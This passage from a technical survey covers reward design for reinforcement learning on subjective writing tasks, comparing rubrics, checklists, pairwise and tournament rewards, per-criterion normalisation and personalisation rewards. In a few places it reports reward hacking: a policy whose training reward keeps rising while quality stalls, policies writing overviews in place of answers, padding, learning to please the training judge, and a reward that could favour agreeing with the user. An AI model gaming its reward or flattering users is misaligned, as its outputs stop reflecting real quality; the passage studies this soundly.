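HealthBench scores answers with rubrics, and in the main experiments GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing. This favours policies trained on rubrics. GPQA-Diamond avoids this problem, and the gain there was much smaller. Medicine and science also have facts that a rubric can list. For creative writing, *Rubric Curriculum RL* includes a run of the Rubrics as Rewards method on short fiction. The trained 4-billion-parameter model won 57.5% of comparisons with its untrained version, judged by GPT-5.2. Its win rate levelled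 off within a few hundred steps while the training reward kept rising, which is a sign of reward hacking.

### Where the criteria come from

Experts can write the criteria themselves, as physicians did for HealthBench, but this is slow when every training prompt needs its own rubric. Gunjal and colleagues had models write the rubrics instead, usually with a reference answer as a guide. Without a reference, the choice of model made a modest difference. Policies trained with rubrics from six different models scored between 31.1% and 34.2%, and GPT-4o's rubrics gave the best result. Most subjective prompts have no reference answer, so these lower figures are probably more relevant.

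Another approach is to derive the criteria from sample responses. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled responses of varying quality from four small models and asked a 72-billion-parameter model to list the ways a response could fail. Each failure became a yes-or-no question with an importance score from 0 to 100. For the condolence letter, a few clumsy drafts would probably suggest the "bright side" criterion faster than the request alone. In a manual comparison on 50 instructions, the researchers preferred these checklists in 56% of cases and checklists written from the instruction alone in 38%. Training on the response-based checklists also gave better results on two of three benchmarks and about the same on the third.

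In early experiments, policies sometimes learned to write an overview of the response instead of the response itself. To prevent this, Viswanathan and colleagues added the same requirement to every checklist, which was that the response address the request directly and in a suitable tone.

To score a response, the judge gave each item a number from 0 to 100. It did this 25 times, and a program averaged the numbers to reduce random variation. For items that code can check, such as whether a word appears, the program averaged the judge's score with the result of a test. The weighted average over all items was the response's score. Viswanathan and colleagues then trained with DPO, not GRPO, on pairs of responses whose scores differed clearly on at least one item. They used the same procedure with other sources of scores, starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

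| Source of scores | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork reward model | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

With the same judge and the same 25 samples, the checklist turned a loss into a gain on all four benchmarks. The paper's example of two Spanish translations of a greeting, one correct and one full of garbled characters, suggests why. The judge gave both translations 100 without the checklist, but gave them 95.2 and 0 with it.

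The paper's title is broader than the results in the table support. The checklist beat the reward model on InFoBench and FollowBench, which measure whether a response satisfies explicit constraints. The reward model did better on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, which compare responses to general requests and are closer to subjective tasks. Its lead on AlpacaEval was wide, and it was still ahead, 41.5 to 37.1, when scores were adjusted for length.

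Scoring two responses to each of the 130,000 instructions took about four days on eight H100 GPUs. A GRPO run with 16 rollouts per prompt would require scoring eight times as many responses. Reducing the number of samples from 25 to five more than halved the time and kept much of the benefit, though the gains on FollowBench became less consistent.

### Partial credit and tied groups

If the judge had only decided whether each condolence letter was acceptable, all four might have passed, and GRPO would have learned nothing from them. The rubric gave them four different totals. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, a study from the investment company Vanguard, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) examined how often this happens in practice. They trained a small model to rewrite questions as search queries.

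They had about 100 rewrites graded, with an explanation of what made each one good or bad, and condensed the explanations into four criteria:

- preserving what the user wants to know (weight 0.35)
- keeping the important names and terms (0.25)
- being specific (0.25)
- being a clean, searchable query (0.15)

A judge scores each criterion 0, 1 or 2, using a short description of each score. The reward combines this rubric score with a search score, which depends on how many passages containing the answer the search finds and how high they rank.

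Before training, they sampled groups of eight rewrites and counted how many groups had differing rewards. With a pass/fail reward for finding the answer, only 6.5% did. The graded search measure raised this to 41.4%, and adding the rubric raised it to about 44%. In more than half the groups, all eight rewrites still received the same reward, perhaps because a short query leaves little room for variation. Longer outputs such as letters and stories should tie less often.

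The graded search measure gave more varied rewards, but training on it alone barely improved the search. The answer appeared in the top three results 71.94% of the time, compared with 71.91% when the original question was used without rewriting. Adding the rubric raised this to 74.00%. Pass/fail training gave 67.96%, but the trainer replaced tied groups with fresh ones only in the graded runs, so the comparison with pass/fail overstates the effect of the reward alone. This difference doesn't affect the gain from adding the rubric. Two judges from other model families also rated the final answers slightly higher when the rubric was part of training.

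Rubrics also reduce scoring error when a judge's errors on different criteria are independent, because those errors partly cancel in the total. With nine equally weighted criteria, the typical error in the average is a third of the error on one criterion. *Rubric-Grounded RL* makes this argument and adds that shared errors don't average out. For example, a judge biased against plain style may mark a letter down on every criterion.

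A judge can give partial credit even on yes-or-no questions if the program reads the probabilities the judge assigns to "Yes" and "No" instead of the word it writes. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, with Mistral-7B as the judge and four responses per prompt. They counted a group as correctly ranked if every response that met more criteria got a strictly higher total score than every response that met fewer. The judge ranked 75.3% of groups correctly when scores used the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, but only 31.4% when they used its plain yes-or-no verdicts, because wrong verdicts often produced ties.

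But graded verdicts also change how much each criterion counts. Let $\Delta_k$ be the gap between the average score of responses that meet criterion $k$ and the average score of those that don't. The criterion's influence on the reward is $w_k\Delta_k$, not $w_k$. If a judge is very sure which letters fit on a card and less sure which ones sound sincere, length will count for more than sincerity even when the two weights are equal. Rescaling every criterion to make the gaps equal can make the rankings worse. When Fan and colleagues did this using the true labels, the share of correctly ranked groups fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. A small gap often means that the judge can hardly tell the responses apart on that criterion, so enlarging the gap also enlarges the judge's errors. Limiting extreme differences on each criterion worked better, and when they used it as a GRPO reward, it gave the best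 WritingBench score of the methods they compared.

### Normalising each reward separately

GRPO normally adds up the criteria first and normalises the total. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, reverse the order and normalise each reward within the group before adding them up:

$$A_i = \sum_{k} w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i} - \operatorname{mean}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}{\operatorname{std}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}$$

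Here $r_{k,i}$ is reward $k$ for rollout $i$. The weights have to be applied after the normalisation, because normalising would cancel any weights applied before it. A last step normalises the sums across the whole training batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

In the smallest example, two rollouts are scored on two pass/fail rewards, and the first rollout fails both. If the second passes one, the totals are 0 and 1. If it passes both, they are 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 in both cases. Before the batch step, GDPO gives −0.71 and 0.71 in the first case and −1.41 and 1.41 in the second.

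GDPO also gives more weight to rare successes. Suppose one letter in eight uses the memory of the father and four in eight offer specific help. If the two criteria have equal weights, GRPO counts both equally, while GDPO counts the memory about one and a half times as much as the offer. In the table above, every criterion that distinguished the four letters split them evenly, so GDPO would not change the ratios between the advantages.

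GDPO, which normalises each reward separately, helps less with tied totals than Liu, Dong and colleagues suggest. In their example, three rollouts score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other. All the totals are 1, so GRPO gives every rollout an advantage of zero, and they say GDPO would produce non-zero advantages. But the second reward is the exact opposite of the first, so with equal weights the normalised values cancel and every advantage is still zero. Separate normalisation can break such ties when the weights differ or there are more than two rewards.

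In experiments on using software tools, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO over five runs, and it followed the required format more often with GDPO. On AIME math problems, with one reward for correct answers and another for staying under 4,000 tokens, another 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. In the code experiments that used three rewards, models trained with the two methods passed about the same share of tests, but those trained with GDPO produced fewer bugs and fewer overlong answers.

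Adjusting the weights had little effect when one reward was much easier to earn than the other. Halving the weight on length hardly changed how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better, and raised GDPO's AIME score from 53.1% to 57.7%. For the condolence letter, this would mean rewarding brevity only if the letter acknowledges the death.

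None of these tasks was subjective, and most of the rewards came from exact rules. GDPO is riskier with judges' scores, because it scales chance differences on one criterion to the same spread as real differences on another. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, which also normalises criteria separately, warns that if every response in a group fails an essential criterion, the least bad one could still get full credit. *PAPO* (2026) avoids part of this problem on tasks with a checkable answer by normalising rubric scores only among the correct responses. For open-ended generation, the baselines in *MatrixReward* (2026) include GDPO with a separate judge score for each criterion.

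### How small a judge can be

A rubric breaks a hard judgement into easier ones, which should help weaker judges most. Gunjal and colleagues found some evidence of this when they trained policies with judges of different sizes. Adding a rubric raised the policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7% with Qwen-7B as the judge, and from 25.3% to 27.9% with GPT-4o-mini. But the pattern is uneven, since the rubric barely helped with a 14-billion-parameter judge.

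*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests judges as small as 1.7 billion parameters. When a model of that size wrote its verdicts on science rubrics, they agreed poorly with GPT-4o's, scoring 0.443 on macro-F1, a measure that gives "met" and "not met" equal importance. The researchers then left the model unchanged and trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict GPT-4o's verdict from the model's internal activations after it had read the response and the criterion. This raised agreement to 0.835, compared with 0.609 for an 8-billion-parameter model that wrote its verdicts.

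They next used the judges as GRPO rewards for a 4-billion-parameter policy, with GPT-4o scoring the finished policy on the same kind of rubric:

| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4o | Policy's final score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0.232 |
| 0.6B, probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7B, probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4B, probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8B, probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| 8B, written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 |

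The 1.7B probe produced the best policy and used 2.3 hours of judging time, compared with 25 hours for the written verdicts. The whole run was only about a fifth shorter, because the judge worked in parallel and the policy still had to write its responses. Training the probe took 500 responses labelled by GPT-4o, at a cost of about $2.43.

The larger probes agreed with GPT-4o more often but trained worse policies. Xie and colleagues suggest that these probes gave many rollouts scores close to the maximum, so scores varied little within each GRPO group. If that is right, a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of responses is a poor guide to how well it will work for GRPO, and it makes sense to check the spread of its scores on the policy's own rollouts before choosing it.

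The probe had learned from GPT-4o's verdicts, while the 8B judge that wrote out its verdicts had not. GPT-4o also set the final scores, so the comparison doesn't show that a small model judges better than a large one. Two checks make it less likely that the policy merely learned GPT-4o's preferences. In a blind comparison, members of the research team preferred the trained policy's answer to the untrained one's on 72 of 100 questions, and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose from 33.5% to 38.8%.

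All of this was on science questions. The researchers also checked GPT-4o's own verdicts on a more general set of rubrics and agreed with about 91% of them by weight. They mostly disagreed on softer criteria such as completeness, specificity and clarity, which make up much of a rubric for a letter of condolence. A probe trained on those verdicts would learn GPT-4o's opinion on the criteria where people are most likely to disagree with it.

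## Rewards from comparing responses in the same group

Suppose a user asks a model playing a pirate captain how to survive the first day in a new office. A judge that scores one reply on its own may give it 8 out of 10, then 7 on another run, and may also give an 8 to a slightly better reply. *UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls such a score ambiguous without a fixed reference. A judge that picks the better of two replies needs no scale, because it compares them directly with each other.

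Part of this argument doesn't apply to GRPO, because its normalisation already cancels differences in how harshly a judge scores different prompts. However, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tournament-GRPO* that rollouts for the same prompt often get nearly equal scores, which makes the advantages noisy. This gets worse as the policy learns to meet the easy criteria every time and the scores bunch near the top. A judge that has to pick the better of two replies still separates them.

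GRPO still needs one number per rollout, but a comparison only shows which of two responses is better. Researchers have tried several ways of choosing the pairs and combining the results into a score for each rollout.

### One random opponent

The cheapest method is bootstrapped relative policy optimisation (BRPO), from *Writing-Zero*. It draws one rollout at random from the group and compares the others with it. For each pair, the judge writes down principles that suit the request, criticises both texts and gives each a score from 0 to 10. If $S_i$ is the score of rollout $i$ and $S_{\text{ref}}$ that of its opponent, the reward is

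$$R_i = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } S_i > S_{\text{ref}} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the judge votes more than once, the rollout has to win every vote. BRPO uses $R_i$ directly as the advantage, without subtracting a mean, because a rollout and a randomly drawn opponent are equally likely to be better. A group of eight takes seven judge calls.

The rewards depend heavily on which reply is randomly drawn as the opponent. If it is the best reply in the group, every other reply gets −1, including the second best. BRPO therefore discards a group when the rewards are too lopsided, which for eight rollouts means that at least seven have the same sign. A rollout's reward averaged over all possible opponents is $2w_i - 1$, where $w_i$ is the share of the other rollouts that it beats, so BRPO in effect makes a noisy estimate of that share from few comparisons.

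Writing-Zero trained Qwen3-32B-Base with BRPO and compared it with ordinary GRPO, which used scores from a reward model as its rewards. On 211 in-house writing requests, BRPO scored 3.84, GRPO 2.83 and the untrained model 1.23, according to a separate reward model that tracks human ratings. When training started from a model already fine-tuned for writing, the scores were closer, at 3.93 for BRPO and 3.69 for GRPO. Human evaluators who compared these last two models on 166 requests preferred the BRPO text 28 times and the GRPO text 18 times, and called the other 120 equal, so the difference could easily be chance. The two runs also differed in both the judge and the algorithm, so it is hard to attribute any improvement to comparing responses alone.

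UniCreative adapts the idea to ordinary GRPO. Each rollout is compared with a random groupmate and gets +2 for a win or −2 for a loss, which takes eight judge calls. The reward also subtracts 5 if a short poem begins with an outline or a long story doesn't. A winning poem with an outline therefore scores −3, below the −2 of a losing poem without one, so a win can't make up for the wrong form.

### All pairs, and what happens in a cycle

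Instead of sampling one opponent, the trainer can have the judge compare every pair and use the win rate as the reward:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}[\,i \text{ beats } j\,]$$

The term in the sum is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. A group of eight has 28 pairs, so it needs 28 calls. *ArenaRL* (2026), which trains agents on open-ended tasks, treats this round robin as the gold standard for ranking a group but considers it to require too much computation for large groups, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the group size.

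A judge's preferences may not form a ranking. Say the pirate gives four replies. The judge prefers A to B because A is funnier, B to C because B stays in character, and C to A because C contains some advice. The judge prefers all three to D, which is dull.

| Reply | Beats | Win rate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, D | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| B | C, D | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| C | A, D | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| D | none | 0 | −1.50 |

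With win rates, A, B and C tie, and the update mostly pushes the policy away from D. This seems reasonable, since the judge didn't consistently favour any of the three. But a single reversed verdict can break the tie. If the judge reverses only its verdict on A and C, the win rates of A, B, C and D become 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. A's advantage rises from 0.50 to 1.16, and C's falls from 0.50 to −0.39. Using a single random opponent handles the original cycle worse. If that opponent is A, C gets +1 and B gets −1, although B and C have the same win rate.

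Win rates also don't measure how much better one response is than another. Whenever a judge ranks eight rollouts consistently and without ties, the advantages run from 1.43 for the best to −1.43 for the worst, even if the rollouts are nearly identical and the judge is choosing arbitrarily. Absolute scores may tie too often in such a group, but forced choices can turn random preferences into a full-sized update. Letting the judge declare a tie would partly avoid this.

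### Knockout tournaments

A tournament gets a rough ranking from fewer comparisons. In Tournament-GRPO, the trainer shuffles the rollouts and splits them into small sets. The judge sees each set together with a rubric and picks the winners, which earn one point each and go through to the next round. The whole tournament runs $M$ times with fresh shuffles. If $p_i$ is a rollout's total number of points, and $p_{\text{low}}$ and $p_{\text{high}}$ are the lowest and highest totals in the group, its reward is

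$$r_i = \frac{p_i - p_{\text{low}}}{p_{\text{high}} - p_{\text{low}}}$$

The best rollout gets a reward of 1 and the worst gets 0. The trainer adds 1 if the response has the required format. A knockout tournament that compares eight rollouts in pairs takes 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 judge calls. Comparing four at a time and advancing two from each set takes only three calls, though each call is longer.

A single knockout is crude because half the rollouts score zero, including the second-best if it meets the best in the first round. In the pirate example, suppose A beats B and C beats D in the first round, and C then beats A. C gets two points, A gets one, and B gets zero, just like D. Other draws would make A or B the champion. Over many repeats, the average points approach the same three-way tie as with win rates.

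Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write research reports and tested it on Deep Research Bench. After one pass through the data, five methods that based rewards on absolute scores averaged 38.98, and the best reached 42.79. Using win rates over all pairs of responses as rewards gave 46.25, and the best tournament method gave 52.28. After the second pass, the best scores were 50.71 for absolute scoring, 50.57 for all pairs and 55.09 for tournaments.

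Each tournament figure is the best of ten settings, and each setting was run only once. The average across all ten was 47.1 after the first pass and 51.8 after the second, only about a point above all-pairs comparison both times. More repeats should make the ranking more reliable, but the scores vary erratically with the number of repeats. With knockouts between pairs, three repeats gave 47.8 after the second pass and four gave 55.0. This looks more like variation between training runs than an effect of the design. The advantage of comparison over absolute scoring is also less certain than the first-pass results suggest, since GDPO, which normalises absolute scores on each criterion separately, caught up with all-pairs comparison on the second pass.

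Training with comparisons can take much longer than training with absolute scores, even when the number of judge calls is similar. A single knockout used seven calls per prompt and absolute scoring about eight, but training took 59.7 hours with the knockout and 11.5 with absolute scores. The knockout is slower because the judge has to read several long reports per call and each round has to wait for the one before. Training with comparisons of all pairs took 88.6 hours.

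### Comparing on one criterion at a time

One overall verdict per pair mixes humour, character and usefulness, which is how the pirate cycle arose. *MatrixReward* uses a separate verdict for each criterion of a rubric. A win counts 1, a tie ½ and a loss 0, and rollout $i$'s win rate $M_{ik}$ on criterion $k$ is its average over opponents. A group of eight has 28 pairs, so four criteria take 28 × 4 = 112 calls. A version that gets all the verdicts on a pair in one call needs 28.

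The method then sets the weights. A criterion counts for more if the win rates on it vary widely within the group, and for less if they closely follow the win rates on other criteria. A formula blends these weights with the ones written into the rubric. Finally, the method constructs two imaginary rollouts from the weighted and rescaled win rates, one with the group's best value on every criterion and one with the worst. If $D_i^+$ is a rollout's distance from the best and $D_i^-$ its distance from the worst, the reward is

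$$r_i = \frac{D_i^-}{D_i^+ + D_i^-}$$

Unlike an average, this formula favours balance in strong replies and unevenness in weak ones. For example, with two equally weighted criteria whose best and worst values are 1 and 0, and ignoring the rescaling, a reply with values of 0.9 and 0.3 gets a reward of 0.57, while one with the same average but 0.6 on both gets 0.60. Among weak replies the order flips, so a reply with 0.1 and 0.7 gets 0.43, while one with 0.4 on both gets 0.40. It isn't obvious that anyone would want to favour unevenness in weak replies.

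The paper trained Qwen3-8B with many different rewards and the same judge, which makes it the broadest comparison of these designs:

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | WildBench | WritingBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute score | 63.85 | 33.08 | 60.16 | 61.98 | 54.77 |
| Tournament-GRPO | 76.56 | 33.66 | 59.63 | 61.43 | 57.82 |
| ArenaRL | 76.04 | 34.82 | 61.87 | 61.73 | 58.62 |
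| Plain pairwise ranking | 83.08 | 40.93 | 60.36 | 61.58 | 61.49 |
| MatrixReward, 28 calls | 83.45 | 40.90 | 61.09 | 63.47 | 62.23 |
| MatrixReward, 112 calls | 85.35 | 41.23 | 61.83 | 63.66 | 63.02 |

All five comparison methods beat absolute scoring by a wide margin on AlpacaEval, where a judge also compares two responses. On Arena-Hard, which works the same way, plain pairwise ranking and the two versions of MatrixReward led absolute scoring by about 8 points, but Tournament-GRPO and ArenaRL led by less than 2. For anyone training a model to write, the WritingBench results are less encouraging than the averages. That benchmark scores each text separately, and three of the five methods did slightly worse on it than absolute scoring, while the best improved on absolute scoring by only 1.7 points. The same model served as the judge in training and testing, so the policies may have learned,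 in part, to win that judge's comparisons.

Most of MatrixReward's advantage comes from comparing responses rather than from its weighting. Feeding absolute scores into the same formulas gave an average of 57.86. The full method used 2.00 billion judge tokens, almost four times the 0.52 billion used by the 28-call version, and its average was 0.8 points higher. Absolute scoring with DAPO, the strongest of the absolute methods at 56.09, used 0.07 billion.

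### Position bias and the strength of the opponent

Judges that compare two texts tend to favour one position. Writing-Zero reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the first text the higher score about 60% of the time, even though each pair appeared in both orders. The paper's own judge initially preferred the second text, but training it on pairs in both orders moved it towards an even split.

Randomizing the order helps, but it only turns this bias into noise. Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, judge each pair in both orders and keep a verdict only if the same response wins both times. They train small models on role-play and divide each group into random pairs, so eight rollouts form four pairs and need eight judge calls. The update excludes rollouts whose verdicts conflict. To discourage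 padding, they also give longer winners less reward, so a winner twice as long as the shortest winner in the group gets half as much.

Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-RL*, compare each response with a text written by another model. They always put the policy's response second, where they expect it to be at a disadvantage. Using only one order halves the number of calls, so a group of eight needs eight. It is also fair within a group, because every response has the same disadvantage. The reward is 1 for beating the other text, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss.

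On WritingBench, this reward raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 83.71 to 86.98, while absolute scoring raised it to 84.50. Some of the difference may come from giving the judge a good text for comparison, which the absolute scorer lacked. Gunjal and colleagues got a large gain on medical questions just by showing the judge a reference answer when it gave an overall grade.

The quality of the opposing text mattered more than the choice between comparison and scoring:

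| Opposing text | WritingBench score |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 83.71 |
| The policy's own earlier text | 86.80 |
| Text from Qwen-Plus | 86.98 |
| Text from DeepSeek-R1 | 86.15 |
| Best available text for each prompt | 82.51 |

Training against the best texts left the model worse than before. It hardly ever won at first, so most rewards were zero, and in GRPO a group that loses every comparison gives no signal. Texts that are too weak are also a problem, because the model soon beats them every time. Lei and colleagues therefore give each prompt a list of texts in increasing order of quality and move to the next one whenever the model wins. This averaged 84.49 over three benchmarks, compared with 83.41 without a schedule. Most of their runs used PPO, but one with GRPO averaged 84.51.

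Comparing rollouts within a group automatically matches the opponent's strength to the policy's, since the opponent comes from the current policy and improves with it. The drawback is that responses are never compared with anything better than the policy can already write.

### Which judge to use for comparisons

The Writing-Zero judge agreed with held-out preferences on creative writing 57.5% of the time, compared with 64.7% for the reward model it was tested against, which had far more training data. Training with the judge still produced the better policy on the team's own automatic test.

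Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied this gap in story writing in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, some of which reasoned before choosing a story while others just named the winner. They trained the policies with online DPO instead of GRPO, with the judge choosing between two new stories from the policy at each step. A 32-billion-parameter evaluator, trained on Reddit votes, supplied the reference scores.

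The judges that reasoned were more accurate on a fixed set of human stories at every size. But in seven of eight matched settings, the judges that answered directly produced policies with a higher peak rating. More training could also make a judge more accurate but less useful. For one reasoning judge, the checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than the checkpoint with 82.3%.

It is uncertain which kind of judge is better, because the reference evaluator also answered directly and came from the same model family. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different model to compare the resulting stories, it preferred those from policies trained with direct-answer judges in only 42 of 80 cases. The two kinds of judge had also been trained by different methods, so reasoning itself may not have caused the weaker results. The effect of judge size is clearer. With a 4-billion-parameter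 policy and direct-answer judges, moving from a 4-billion to a 14-billion-parameter judge raised the peak Elo rating from 1488 to 1719. Using a judge larger than the policy can therefore help, although the gains were less regular with reasoning judges.

### When a reward depends on the other rollouts

In ordinary GRPO, a rollout's reward depends only on that rollout, so subtracting the group mean reduces noise without changing what the policy learns on average. Win rates within the group and bonuses for differing from the rest of the group also depend on the other rollouts. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that GRPO can then optimize a different objective from the one the designer wrote down.

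The simplest case has two rollouts. Each gets its own quality score, $q_1$ or $q_2$, plus a bonus $\lambda d$ for the distance $d$ between them, where $\lambda$ is the weight of the bonus. The mean reward is $(q_1+q_2)/2 + \lambda d$, so the first rollout's advantage before any scaling is

$$(q_1 + \lambda d) - \left(\frac{q_1+q_2}{2} + \lambda d\right) = \frac{q_1 - q_2}{2}$$

The bonus cancels out because both rollouts received it, so it raised the mean by as much as it raised each reward. Two good replies therefore produce zero advantages whether they are different or identical, whatever the value of $\lambda$.

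With more rollouts, part of the bonus survives. An unusual reply earns a bonus for itself, but it also makes every other reply more distinctive and raises their rewards. GRPO subtracts those gains from the unusual reply's advantage, when they should count in its favour. In general, if $\text{own}(y)$ is the reward that response $y$ can expect and $\text{ext}(y)$ is the total that the other rollouts can expect alongside it, the update raises

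$$\text{own}(y) + \alpha\,\text{ext}(y), \qquad \alpha = -\frac{1}{G-1}$$

Maximising the group's average reward would require $\alpha = 1$. For a bonus based on distances between pairs, GRPO keeps a fraction $(G-2)/(2(G-1))$ of the intended weight. This fraction is zero for two rollouts, a third for four and three-sevenths for eight, and is always below a half. The formula applies when GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, but dividing by it doesn't restore the bonus for two rollouts.

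For an additive bonus, the designer can compensate by raising $\lambda$ by a factor of 3 for groups of four and 7/3 for groups of eight. This correction doesn't work when the reward multiplies quality by distance, as in the existing method DARLING. With two rollouts and a reward of $q_i(1+\lambda d)$, the first rollout's advantage is $\tfrac{1}{2}(q_1-q_2)(1+\lambda d)$. A larger $\lambda$ pushes the policy harder towards the better rollout, especially when the two are very different.

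Gao and colleagues tested the theory on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions with the distribution of answers in many countries. A 9-billion-parameter model had to answer as a randomly chosen adult from a given country, so that its answers over many samples would match the real distribution. The reward was twice the share of people who gave the chosen answer, minus the share of other rollouts that chose it. With two rollouts, the subtracted share cancels just as the distance bonus did. This leaves only the answer's popularity, so the best policy is always to give the most common answer.

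The model did almost exactly that. On 97% of test items, at least 90% of its answers agreed. Its squared error against the human distribution rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. Groups of four and eight reduced the error only to 0.18. The paper's corrected method, Team-GRPO, removes each rollout in turn, recomputes the group's reward, and credits the rollout with the difference. With only two rollouts, it uses an estimate instead. Team-GRPO reached an error of 0.07 to 0.08 at all three group sizes. It needs no extra judge calls for rewards based on pairs.

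Win rates are less of a problem. Every comparison has one winner and one loser, so the average win rate in a group is always a half. Subtracting the mean removes a constant, and the paper classes win rates on their own as harmless. But because the average is fixed, the training reward can't show whether the policy is improving, so measuring improvement requires an outside test.

Gao and colleagues show that, in groups of more than two, updates from this kind of contest are not guaranteed to move towards the maximum of any objective. In the pirate example, if most replies came to resemble A, replies like C would win most comparisons and become more common, and then replies like B would start to win. The policy could keep cycling through these kinds of reply without getting better.

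### Loss of variety

Training tends to make a policy repeat itself even when the reward doesn't depend on the other responses in the group. Raychev and colleagues found that 94% of the stories from one of their policies, at its highest-rated point, had the same opening line. The evaluator compared stories one pair at a time, so it was not set up to penalize repetition across many stories. Someone who reads a single story may not notice the problem, but a thousand users who each ask for a story would get much the same one.

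Gao and colleagues measured the same effect with NoveltyBench, which takes ten answers to each open-ended prompt and counts how many are really different. They trained on real user requests and multiplied a reward model's score by a diversity term with $\lambda = 2$. First-answer quality is on the benchmark's own scale:

| Training | Different answers out of 10 | Quality of first answer |
|---|---|---|
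| None | 4.33 | 7.58 |
| GRPO, 2 rollouts | 2.65 | 9.04 |
| GRPO, 8 rollouts | 3.51 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, 2 rollouts | 4.56 | 8.51 |
| Team-GRPO, 8 rollouts | 4.55 | 8.70 |

The model trained by GRPO with two rollouts gave the same icebreaker question eight times out of ten when asked for the single best one. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.25 to 2 made its training groups less varied, as the theory predicts. Team-GRPO kept about as much variety as the untrained model, but the quality of its first answer was roughly half a point lower. That tradeoff seems reasonable for story ideas, but less so for advice where one answer is best.

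The reward that Cao and colleagues use for role-play measures variety differently. A model converts each response into a vector that represents its meaning, and responses further from the centre of their subgroup get a larger bonus. If all the responses are about equally far from the centre, none of them gets a bonus, so the method doesn't reward trivial differences in wording. Their trained models produced about 30% more clusters of distinct responses per group than GRPO did. Because this bonus also depends on the other rollouts, GRPO's mean subtraction probably weakens it, but evidently doesn't remove it. A response far from the centre can also be merely odd. The bonus alone doesn't distinguish a fresh pirate joke from an off-topic reply, so only the judge's comparisons limit the reward for odd responses.

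## Rewards for personalisation

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to polish an email declining a picnic because of hay fever. A few weeks later, the same user asks for something to do on a free Saturday in May. A walk through a wildflower meadow would suit most people, but not this user. A judge that sees only the request and the response can't account for the hay fever, so the reward needs information about the user. The hard part is finding out what the user prefers. GRPO itself needs no change, as long as every rollout in a group answers the same request from the same user.

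### From a preference to a question

*PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan et al., 2025) avoids this problem by inventing the users. GPT-5 expanded 1,000 short character sketches into detailed personas and gave them more than 20,000 preferences, some typical of such a person, some atypical and some neutral. For each preference, it then wrote a conversation of two to six turns in which the user asks for help with an everyday task, such as an email or a translation, and reveals the preference only in passing. Some users later change their minds, ask the chatbot to forget something, or paste in a message from someone with different tastes. Each user's conversations together form a history of up to 32,000 tokens.

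GPT-5 also wrote new requests that depend on these preferences, each with four possible responses. All four have to be reasonable, but only one fits the user. For the free Saturday, they might be the meadow walk, a riverside picnic, a flower show and a photography exhibition. A question entered the dataset only if it passed these checks, with several GPT-5 votes at each stage:

- Nobody can answer it correctly without the conversation history.
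- The option marked as correct reflects the user's preference.
- None of the other options does.
- The text is clean, with no leftovers such as "Sure, here is the answer".

About 30% of the questions passed the checks. The first check removes questions whose answer stands out for some other reason, such as being the most detailed, and the third removes questions with two defensible answers. Personalisation suits multiple choice better than poetry does, because the answer key follows from a recorded fact about the user rather than an annotator's taste.

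A judge can also use the recorded preference to score free responses. It checks whether the response reflects that preference, without having to infer it from 32,000 tokens of conversation. But the test is narrow, so a dull or impractical plan for Saturday can pass as long as it avoids pollen. If the recorded preference is an opinion, the same reward could favour agreeing with the user.

### The training run

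Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 18,000 questions and tested it on 5,000 others about different personas. They started with 300 steps of supervised fine-tuning, then ran GRPO for about 500 steps, with 32 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt. 80% of the prompts were multiple-choice questions. The other 20% were open-ended, and three copies of GPT-5-Chat judged the responses.

This mixture also reduces the number of verdicts needed from judges. The run produced about 128,000 rollouts, of which about 26,000 were free responses. Three judges assessed each free response, for a total of about 77,000 verdicts. A run with only open-ended prompts would have needed about 384,000.

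| Model | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 45.6% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO with the full history | 53.8% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO with a memory | 55.2% | 60.7% |

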